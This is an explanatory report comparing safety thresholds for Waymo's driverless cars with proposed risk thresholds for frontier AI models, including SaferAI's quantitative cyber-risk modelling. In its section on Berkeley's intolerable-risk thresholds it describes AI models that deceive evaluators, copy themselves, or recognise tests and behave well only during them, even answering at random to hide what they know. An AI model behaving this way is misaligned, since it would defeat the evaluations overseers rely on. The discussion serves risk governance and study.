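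Careful and competent drivers have no official crash rate because nobody records how many miles they drive, but researchers can estimate one. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe one such estimate, Noah Goodall's "model driver" benchmark, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Goodall used studies of everyday driving to adjust the overall crash rate to that of a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver.

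A regulator could instead ask which policy leads to the fewest harms overall. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues that widespread use would make the cars improve faster. Even slightly safer cars would save some lives immediately. About 39,300 people died on US roads in 2024. If cars 10% safer than human drivers had driven a tenth of the miles, about 390 fewer people would have died. The argument is weaker if developers could improve the cars just as fast in simulation, and allowing the cars early means accepting that some people will die from an early version's mistakes.

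The car industry's standards define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". This definition sets no numerical limit and makes no comparison with human drivers, so each company has to explain which risks are unreasonable. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to do this.

### How Waymo approves new software

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues describe the twelve criteria that Waymo, their employer, uses before releasing a new version. Six of the criteria concern how the car drives.

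| Criterion | What Waymo measures | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Crashes and likely injuries in test conflicts started by another road user | A reference driver, such as a model of an unimpaired person watching the danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity | A human crash rate adjusted for a fair comparison |
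| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and on the road | Pass marks and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the setting |
| High-severity situations | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind turn up | Requirements for coverage and driving skill |

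The other six cover design hazards, cybersecurity, tests of safety requirements, software bugs, tracking of remaining risks and monitoring after release. Engineers grade each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Any risk that stays above "very low" after safeguards becomes an "escalated issue", which needs a review, an approval and a deadline.

A new version of Waymo's driving system has no record on public roads, so the company has to predict its crash rate. To do this, Waymo combines data on collisions and near-collisions from testing and earlier operations with simulations of how such events could have turned out.

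Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation. The expert responsible for each method proposes a target, a steering committee of senior leaders reviews it, and the company's Safety Board approves it. After the evaluation, the experts report the results and the committee drafts a recommendation. The board then decides whether to release the software, how many miles the fleet may drive and in which cities, and how quickly the new version will reach every car. Limiting mileage also limits harm because, as with the bank's chatbot, the same error rate does more harm at a larger scale.

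The board weighs the twelve results together instead of combining them into a score. No criterion has formal priority, though single events have blocked releases in the past. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. That is plausible, but without a single score the board has a lot of discretion. Waymo does not publish the targets in this framework, so an outsider can't tell whether a version met all of them or the board accepted a miss. A separate team tests the process by writing a safety case, but its members and reviewers also work inside the company.

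### What the crash records show

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025). It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, and takes its human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

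Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. The human baseline covers passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

| Most serious outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
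|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on those counts, with the human rate taken as exact. The rows overlap because a crash with a serious injury also counts as a crash with an injury.

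The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the baseline. The largest correction to the baseline is for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate. Cheap taxis could also add traffic, which matters if the aim is to reduce total harm. But at the corrected rates, injuries would increase only if more than five driverless miles replaced each mile that people used to drive.

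Waymo's staff produced these figures, but a separate study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers first judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of those in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

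The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others do not publish their driverless mileage. The evidence therefore supports a conclusion only about Waymo, and other companies' records could be much worse.

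### RAND's 275 million miles

Injuries are common enough to compare in this way, but deaths are much rarer. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than people. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. The rule of three from the bank's test applies here with miles in place of conversations, so 95% confidence takes about three divided by the death rate:

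miles needed ≈ 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 274 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million.

Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026 and, at millions of miles a week, will have passed that total soon afterwards. But the figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, two to 578 million and three to 711 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in them. As in the bank's test, a good fleet can also fail. A fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have only a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

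By 2024 the human rate had risen to 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues object to the units. When two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death, but each car has been in a fatal crash. An operator counts its own vehicles' crashes, so the human figure should count vehicles too. If there were 1.5 vehicles in fatal crashes for every death (an invented ratio), the fleet would need only 183 million miles. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for taxis on city streets.

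### Which drivers and which roads

Whether a driverless car passes a comparison with human drivers can depend on the city. Waymo's baseline for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a car with a rate of 3 would be worse than human drivers in Phoenix and better than those in San Francisco. The district matters too. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove mostly in busier areas, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the average. Comparing the service with the whole county would have made it look too good at first and too bad later.

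Waymo's weighting by district corrects for much of this. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but the weighting does not adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

Critics could also compare driverless cars with better drivers or better cars. Waymo and Swiss Re, an insurer of insurance companies, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. Professional drivers are harder to study. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that autonomous cars with a human supervisor crashed about as often as Uber drivers in San Francisco, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in its pilot there. Waymo says there are still no public data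 on ride-hailing drivers that cover a wide range of crash outcomes.

These disputes matter more for a car that is slightly safer than the average driver than for one that is much safer. If careful and competent drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below theirs. To match Waymo, their rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average. Beating the average driver is a weak standard, but Waymo's injury record would probably meet a considerably stronger one.

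### When the average hides a problem

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* brings legal, regulatory and wider ethical questions into the decision about whether a vehicle is safe enough. Another problem with relying on net risk is that total harm can fall while one group of people becomes worse off. Over the miles that Waymo has driven, human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians. If Waymo had had 186, with its other crashes unchanged, its total number of injury crashes would still be 65% below the human figure. It would easily pass a test based on the average while doubling the danger to pedestrians.

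In fact, Waymo had 7 such crashes. Compared with human drivers, it also had 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, so the gains for other road users did not come from putting these groups at greater risk. Its smallest significant improvement was in rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers', because Waymo's improvement in other kinds of crash was much larger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares crash types by their share of the total, which works for companies that don't publish mileage, but a crash type can have a larger share even when its rate is lower.

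Broad categories can still hide mistakes that people rarely make. A driverless car might block an ambulance for ten minutes, and the patient could die without any crash for Waymo to report. Waymo's criterion on impeded progress covers some of this danger. Britain's standard addresses it more directly because it requires a car to move out of the way, as a careful driver would, whatever the average crash rate. But applying such a standard without exceptions could lead to more deaths. If a regulator withdrew Waymo's fleet over one strange fault, and human drivers took over its journeys at the rates in the table, they would have about 19 serious crashes for each one Waymo has now. It makes more sense to treat the average as a minimum requirement, set separate limits for groups such as pedestrians, and restrict the service where the fault occurs until the company repairs it.

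### Whether new software resets the evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software, and the next version may drive differently. A strict regulator could restart the count at each release. But at five million miles a week, a version would take more than a year to reach RAND's figure, and the company would probably have replaced it by then.

A crash rate based on every mile ever driven can hide a recent decline in safety. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes over 10 million miles, the all-time rate would rise by less than 4%. A rolling window, which includes only recent driving, would show the change sooner. The latest 10 million miles would contain about 13 injury crashes instead of 7. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing results for several windows, and choosing the windows before the analysis so that nobody can pick the most flattering one.

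Waymo replies that it judges a new version by the twelve release criteria, not the old crash totals, and uses the crash record to check whether the criteria have worked. This is a good answer for small updates within the same cities. It is less convincing for new sensors or a move to snowy roads, where past success shows less about the next release.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to judge

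A mile of driving is a convenient unit because most miles involve roughly the same task. A general-purpose model has no equivalent unit. A million conversations might include recipes, legal advice and a few attempts to break into a hospital's computers, and an average over all of them would reveal little about the attacks.

Harm from driverless cars is also easier to observe. A crash happens at a known place and time, and the car's sensors record it. A criminal who gets help from an AI model may attack months later, and investigators may never learn that the model played a part. There is also no good human baseline for such attacks, since nobody counts the ones that criminals would have attempted without the model and failed to carry out.

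Waymo could also start with a few cars in one city and learn from minor crashes before it expanded, and it can still suspend the service. An AI developer can also release a model gradually, but a year without a disaster is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a hundred years. The developer also cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

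## Deriving capability thresholds from a stated level of risk

The developer of a general-purpose model can test what the model is able to do, although it has no miles to count. It can also try to estimate beforehand how capable the model would have to be to cause more harm than people are willing to accept. The bank did something similar when it turned ten harmed customers a month into an error rate of 1 in 2,000. For a model that criminals might use, the calculation has more steps, and most of the numbers come from expert judgement.

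### Acceptable risk first

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposed that developers derive capability thresholds from a stated limit on risk. A developer first states how much risk would be too much. For example, it might say that the likelihood of cybercriminals using its model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. It then builds a risk model, which describes the steps from the AI's abilities to the harm, often with a probability for each step. The developer uses the risk model to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and sets the capability threshold at that level. When a new AI model is ready, staff test its abilities and base their decisions mainly on the results.

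Koessler and colleagues give other reasons to begin with risk, besides the value of setting a limit before there is a finished model to defend. The public cares about harm, and an ability such as writing malicious software is only a sign that harm may follow. A common measure of risk also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. If one team accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a billion-dollar loss while another spends heavily to prevent a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss, the company could reduce its total risk by moving money from the second team to the first. It would not notice this if each team's threshold specified only an ability.

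The main argument against deriving thresholds this way is that risk estimates are unreliable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from biology, where researchers have had much longer to work on estimating risk. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that an accidental release from a laboratory could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other experts disputed even that range. If a government had set its limit at once in 2,000 years, the estimate could not have shown whether laboratories met it. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and if its risk model has a dozen uncertain inputs, it can choose a convenient value for each.

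Setting the limit also forces a company or regulator to make three trade-offs about values. One is between harms and benefits, since a model that finds software flaws for criminals also finds them for the people who repair them. Another is between safety and the cost of safeguards, which British law handles through ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The last is how cautious to be under uncertainty, such as whether to judge a model by the best estimate of its risk or a pessimistic one. A company that sets only a capability threshold makes the same trade-offs without telling anyone. It therefore doesn't avoid the hard and controversial choices that some people would count as an argument against risk thresholds.

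Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If a company had to release any model with an estimated risk of 0.9% and block any with 1.1%, the decision would often depend on errors in the estimate. A capability test is easier to repeat and harder to dispute. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to ultimately set the limits.

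This compromise still relies on an unreliable estimate, because somebody has to judge which capability corresponds to the acceptable risk. But they make that judgement earlier, when outsiders have time to examine it and the company has less money at stake. That is an improvement, though a threshold can look precise even when the estimate behind it is bad.

### Limits in pairs

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the French non-profit SaferAI, define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set it through a democratic process. Until regulators do, they want developers to write down their own tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

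The long-term proposal is to state the tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. By this measure, a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion is equal to a certain loss of $10 million a year, though many people would find the first much worse. The short-term version avoids this problem by attaching a probability to a described event, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

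The developer then sets limits on the two kinds of indicator that the bank used. The key risk indicator is usually a test of the model's abilities, and the key control indicator measures its safeguards. The developer links them with a rule that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain strength. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, the developer must protect it against theft to security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

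Risk tolerance, model capability and safeguards depend on each other, so choosing any two fixes the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and the strength of its safeguards can work out how capable a model it may allow. One that knows its tolerance and already has a capable model can work out how strong its safeguards must be. If it can't make them that strong, Campos and colleagues say it must pause development until it can.

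They observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers mostly have to adjust the model's abilities. But once training is finished, those abilities are largely fixed, and the tolerance is the easiest thing left to adjust. The framework therefore puts most of the work before the final training run, when the company sets its tolerance and both kinds of limit, forecasts which abilities the model will probably reach, and starts building the safeguards that take longest.

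Different dangers need different control indicators. The fictional rule about security level 3 concerns theft, and would not stop a customer from using the model to help with an attack. For that danger, Campos and colleagues suggest measuring how easily people can bypass the model's safeguards, or how many attempts succeed each month. For models capable of causing serious harm by themselves, they want positive evidence that the model won't do so. They acknowledge that in early 2025 no method could provide such strong assurance for language models.

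Experts would estimate how test results relate to real-world risk. In a Delphi survey, specialists give estimates separately, see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The survey might ask which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then become the test, and a pass indicates that, in the experts' judgement, the model would raise the group's chance by that amount.

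Campos and colleagues concede that their method needs evidence that isn't yet available. Researchers don't understand in enough detail how AI would lead to many of the harms, and existing methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk within a tolerance. At the end of 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that none of 12 AI companies stated its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm.

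### An invented example

Suppose that a government decides AI may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. Ten criminal groups are able to attempt such an attack. Each tries once a year, and without AI each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success. (All the figures are invented, and for now only one developer's model is good enough to help.)

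If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all ten fail:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰ ≈ 2.0%

The limit is therefore 3.0%. Running the formula backwards gives the chance per attempt that would produce this total:

1 − (1 − 0.030)^(1/10) ≈ 0.30%

AI may raise each group's chance of success from 0.2% to about 0.30%, an uplift of about 0.1 percentage points. This applies to the model as criminals actually encounter it, with its safeguards working. If the safeguards remove 80% of the uplift, only a fifth gets through, so the uplift without them may be five times larger:

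0.2% + (0.1% ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.7%

The developer now needs to know how a model that raises the chance to 0.7% would perform in tests. Dividing the attack into steps helps. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of getting into a suitable network, then a 10% chance of taking control of it unnoticed, then a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage before anyone stops the attack. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance overall. A model that made criminals 1.5 times as likely to succeed at each step would raise the chances to 30%, 15% and 15%, and the total to 0.68%, just inside the limit. A model that tripled their chance of getting in and helped with nothing else would raise the total to 0.6%. The developer can't judge either model by testing only one step.

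Suppose experts study the steps and agree that a model able to take over a simulated company network, unaided, in four of ten test runs would raise the chance of success per attempt to 0.7% without safeguards. The developer can then set the capability threshold at four successes in ten and require safeguards that remove at least 80% of the uplift from a model that reaches it. A more capable model that would raise the chance to 1.2% without safeguards would need safeguards that remove about 90%.

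A company can't observe "80% of the uplift" directly, so it might instead measure the share of harmful requests that its filters block. The two figures can be very different. If a filter blocks each request with 80% probability and a criminal rephrases the request ten times, the chance that at least one version gets through is 89%. The control indicator would have to measure how much a persistent attacker achieves against the filters. The company could, for example, pay skilled testers to attempt whole attacks.

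### When the inputs change

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Chance per attempt that the model may reach without safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71% |
| AI may add only half a percentage point | 0.46% |
| 5 groups instead of 10 | 1.21% |
| 20 groups instead of 10 | 0.46% |
| Safeguards remove 60% of the uplift | 0.46% |
| Safeguards remove 90% of the uplift | 1.22% |
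| Safeguards remove none of it | 0.30% |
| The model attracts 5 new groups | 0.21% |

The last row is the most awkward for a developer because a test of hacking ability would not detect the added risk. Fifteen groups with the old 0.2% chance would have a combined chance of 2.96%, so five new groups would use up almost the whole tolerance even if the model made nobody more skilful. New groups could appear if the model saved criminals enough time or money to make a large attack worth attempting. Campos and colleagues recommend also watching outside signals, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime.

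Overestimating the safeguards also has a large effect. If they remove only 60% of the uplift when the developer assumed 80%, twice as much gets through, and a model at the 0.71% limit would add about two percentage points to the yearly risk instead of one. To leave a safety margin, a developer that was unsure could plan for 60% and accept the lower limit of 0.46%.

The starting chance of 0.2% seems to matter less, but this depends on how AI helps. If the true figure were 0.4%, the permitted uplift without safeguards would still be about half a percentage point. However, experts may find it more natural to say that a model multiplies an attacker's chances. A model that multiplied them by 3.5 would just meet the tolerance with a starting chance of 0.2%, but would add about 1 percentage point with a starting chance of 0.4%.

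The calculation also covers only one scenario. AI might contribute to billion-dollar losses in other ways, such as large-scale fraud, and to harms that no one measures in dollars. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer divides among different abilities, for example by allocating more to coding if the model is meant for coding. Koessler and colleagues advise stricter limits where a company has analysed only a few scenarios, which in effect reserves part of the budget for scenarios it has missed.

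Finally, the government must specify the baseline for measuring AI's contribution to the risk. "Without AI" gives a fixed baseline of 2.0%. If each developer could instead use the models already on sale as its baseline, five releases could each add one percentage point and raise the yearly risk from 2% to 7% without any company exceeding its limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the use of marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline, as widespread and inconsistent.

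### Berkeley's intolerable risks

Raman, Madkour and their co-authors, at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, developed thresholds by starting with outcomes that they think nobody should accept, then looking for warning signs in a model that would appear well before those outcomes. Their November 2024 draft dealt with abilities that malicious people could exploit. After a workshop and other feedback, they expanded the final version to also cover harms that build up gradually when organisations use AI in areas such as healthcare and lending.

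Raman and colleagues propose thresholds in eight categories, shortened here.

| Category | A model crosses the threshold if, for example, |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | it is substantially more useful for an attack than the internet, scientific papers and manuals |
| Cyberattacks | it can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Autonomy | it can copy itself, or substantially speeds up AI research |
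| Persuasion and manipulation | it makes fraud by stolen identity more effective than existing techniques do |
| Deception | it can substantially and persistently deceive the people evaluating it |
| Toxicity | it produces illegal toxic content on request |
| Discrimination | its bias exceeds accepted industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | it can displace many workers and leave large groups with no means to live |

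Only some of these thresholds can work as a test before release. A laboratory can check whether a model produces illegal content, but not whether it will impoverish a large part of the population, because that depends on how employers use it and what governments do for people who lose their jobs. For discrimination, Raman and colleagues mention a common yardstick, which is that the ratio of outcomes between groups should be between 0.8 and 1.2. A system that approved loans for 50% of one group and 35% of another would have a ratio of 0.7, which is outside that range.

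Their most detailed limit concerns weapons that could cause mass casualties. It relies on uplift studies, in which some participants plan a fictitious attack with the internet alone, others also use the model, and experts score the plans. The model presents an intolerable risk if it raises the probability of success at any relevant stage of an attack by at least 25 percentage points. The same figure applies to scores for a plan's accuracy or completeness. For example, the model would reach the limit if plans scored 30% for accuracy in the internet group and 55% in the model group. If the study compares participants with experts, the limit is halfway from novice to expert level, provided this is a rise of at least 10 points.

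Raman and colleagues place the 25-point limit at what they call a "substantial" increase, to stop short of a "severe" one, such as turning a novice into an expert. They don't derive it from a tolerable number of attacks. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err towards safety while data are scarce. They also don't want the limit so low that any detectable effect would count, because that would give developers a reason to run small, insensitive studies. If the plausible range of a result overlaps the threshold, the developer should run a larger study.

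Raman and colleagues are particularly sceptical of safeguards. In early 2025 users could get around almost all of them with carefully worded prompts, or remove them by training the model further, so they want some thresholds to be set as if safeguards had no effect. In the invented cyber example, this would cut the permitted chance per attempt from 0.71% to 0.30%. The case for ignoring safeguards is strongest for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't recall them. For the same reason, they reject comparing a new downloadable model with the previous one, which they call a "slippery slope".

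Setting a numerical limit can be difficult, as it is for deception. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests, which would make every other threshold unreliable. Raman and colleagues suggest, with low confidence, that a developer should stop scaling up a model that correctly identifies which situation it is in at least 60% of the time (random guessing would give 50%), unless there is strong evidence that it shares its developers' aims.

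The proposal doesn't specify how many questions the test should have, but the number affects how often a model that only guesses would score 60% or more. It would do so on 38% of ten-question tests but only about 3% of hundred-question tests. The proposal also notes a problem that a larger test would not solve. A model that understood the test's purpose could answer at random and score about 50% however much it knew.

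### What each approach can justify

The Berkeley paper states that "Intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit would justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. It supports weighing benefits against risks only at lower levels of risk. Koessler and colleagues allow benefits to be considered when setting the limit, and Campos and colleagues allow a developer to take on risk up to its tolerance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of intolerable risk to bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which governments prohibited outright instead of agreeing how many to allow.

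A ban is easier to apply to landmines than to an ability that comes in degrees. Every model that knows some chemistry adds some risk, so anyone who sets a limit above zero has accepted some of it. The 25-point limit also allows some risk, but Raman and colleagues do not say how much. They acknowledge this gap, writing that in ideal conditions an explicit tolerance and estimates of likelihood would accompany their thresholds.

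The cyberattack example shows why the gap matters, although the 25-point figure was set for weapons. If a model raised criminals' chance of taking control unnoticed by 25 points, from 10% to 35%, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise from 0.2% to 0.7%. With safeguards that removed 80% of the uplift, the developer would just meet the government's tolerance. Without them, the developer would exceed that tolerance several times over. If the model added 25 points to all three steps, the chance per attempt would be about 5.5%. Whether a 25-point threshold is cautious or reckless therefore depends on how many steps the model helps with and how hard the remaining ones are, which a developer needs a risk model to work out.

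The Berkeley approach has an advantage when no one can build a credible risk model. A developer can run an uplift study this year and stop at 25 points without agreeing on how many terrorists might attempt an attack. For a new kind of danger, an arbitrary limit low enough to leave some margin is better than waiting for a derived one. The arbitrary limit should be temporary, though, because a company that finds it inconvenient can ask why it isn't 35 points, and no calculation justifies the lower number.

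All three proposals give people outside the company an important role. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (June 2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues wrote that leading models were approaching their developers' own thresholds and that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set and check the limits, and they insist that plans for a model near an intolerable limit include refusing to release it.

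Researchers from Berkeley and SaferAI have since begun working together on the missing estimates. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared SaferAI's scenario-by-scenario method of estimating risk with a proposal to set thresholds using Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each step depends on the others. They drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what good AI risk modelling should look like.

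## Estimating AI-assisted cyber risk in numbers

To derive a capability threshold from a stated level of risk, someone has to estimate how much harm a model with a given test score would add. In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for doing this and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers started with cyberattacks because AI was already adding to the risk and most of the losses can be stated in money.

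The method multiplies four numbers: how many groups attempt an attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, what share of attempts succeed, and how much damage each success does. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, that 1% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. (These figures are invented.) The expected damage is:

50 × 20 × 1% × $500,000 = $5 million a year

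Now suppose that a new AI model attracts ten more groups, gives each group time for 30 attempts, and raises the success rate to 1.5%:

60 × 30 × 1.5% × $500,000 = $13.5 million a year

None of the numbers rises by more than half, but the damage becomes 2.7 times as large.

### From a scenario to a baseline

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps. The first is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The paper's lists for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, many of them unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. The paper keeps a small set of scenarios that represent common attacks and the ways AI is likely to help, and builds a separate risk model for each.

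Next, they split each scenario into the four numbers, and the chance of success into the steps of the attack. They do this using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what attackers do under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. The risk model multiplies the chances of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous one worked. Attackers can attempt some steps in more than one way. If two independent ways into a network have a 20% and a 10% chance of working, and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%. If the attacker can try only one, the chance is at most 20%.

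Narrow steps are easier for experts to judge and easier to match with a test. But two experts may imagine different ways of carrying out the same step, and their combined estimates may then not describe any real attack. A detailed list will also miss some methods that an expert would have allowed for if asked only whether the attacker gets in.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk without AI, from past incidents and statistics. The success rate of attacks is particularly hard to estimate because criminals rarely disclose their failures and companies don't notice or report every attack. An expert reviews each baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved one person and shows only that he could spot planted errors, not that the other nine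 figures were right.

### Linking test scores to attacks

Step four is to choose indicators. Murray and colleagues wanted tests that other researchers trusted, that were relevant to real attacks, and that the best AI models still often failed. They chose two from more than 20 candidates. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. In late 2025, leading models solved more than half of Cybench but only about an eighth of BountyBench.

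In the fifth step, experts link the test results to the numbers in the risk model. They might consider an AI model that can reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to it could write a particular kind of malicious software. They repeat this estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from test score to risk.

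SaferAI collects the answers with a modified Delphi survey, in which experts estimate separately, compare their reasons and then revise. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Experienced forecasters question the experts in an online meeting between the two rounds of estimates. For example, one expert might think AI would raise a group's attempts from 20 a year to 25, because the group has too few people to negotiate with more victims. Another might say 60, because AI could do the negotiating. After the discussion they might move to 35 and 50. They don't have to agree, and any remaining disagreement widens the range of the final result.

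The process is slow. A scenario with ten numbers and five levels of ability requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert, followed by a second round. SaferAI shortens the work by skipping steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. Even so, one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

### Combining the estimates

The last step is to combine the numbers, including the experts' uncertainty about them. Suppose an expert gives these ranges for the invented example with AI.

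| Number | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 | 60 | 110 | 65 |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 30 | 80 | 35 |
| Chance of success | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $700,000 |

The averages come from a standard formula, (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6, which SaferAI uses for quantities with no natural upper limit. Multiplying the best guesses gives $13.5 million, as before. Multiplying the averages gives a higher figure, about $32 million, because every range extends further above the best guess than below it.

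A Monte Carlo simulation shows how widely the total could vary. A computer picks a random value for each number, choosing values near the best guess more often, then multiplies them together and repeats the process thousands of times. In this example, 90% of the totals would lie between roughly $7 million and $80 million, and nearly a fifth would exceed $50 million. If a regulator had set its limit at $50 million, the best guess and the average would both be within it, but the regulator would still have to decide whether it could accept a nearly one-in-five chance of exceeding it.

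When several experts give estimates, SaferAI takes all the values for one run from the same expert, so each run reflects one consistent view. The results show how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, but not how much damage could vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks where rare disasters cause much of the harm.

To compare the result with a risk threshold, a regulator also has to decide how much of the wider risk the scenario represents. Suppose a government lets AI add $100 million a year to ransomware losses, and this scenario accounts for a tenth of those losses. The scenario's share of the limit is then $10 million. On the best guesses, its losses rise by $8.5 million, from $5 million to $13.5 million, which is just within that share.

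### Nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It classifies attackers on a five-level RAND scale, which runs from amateurs to the most capable states.

| Level of attacker | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 (amateurs) | Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get money or passwords |
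| 2 | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| 3 | Overloading a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
| 5 (the most capable states) | Espionage |

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the Delphi study, and nine took part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

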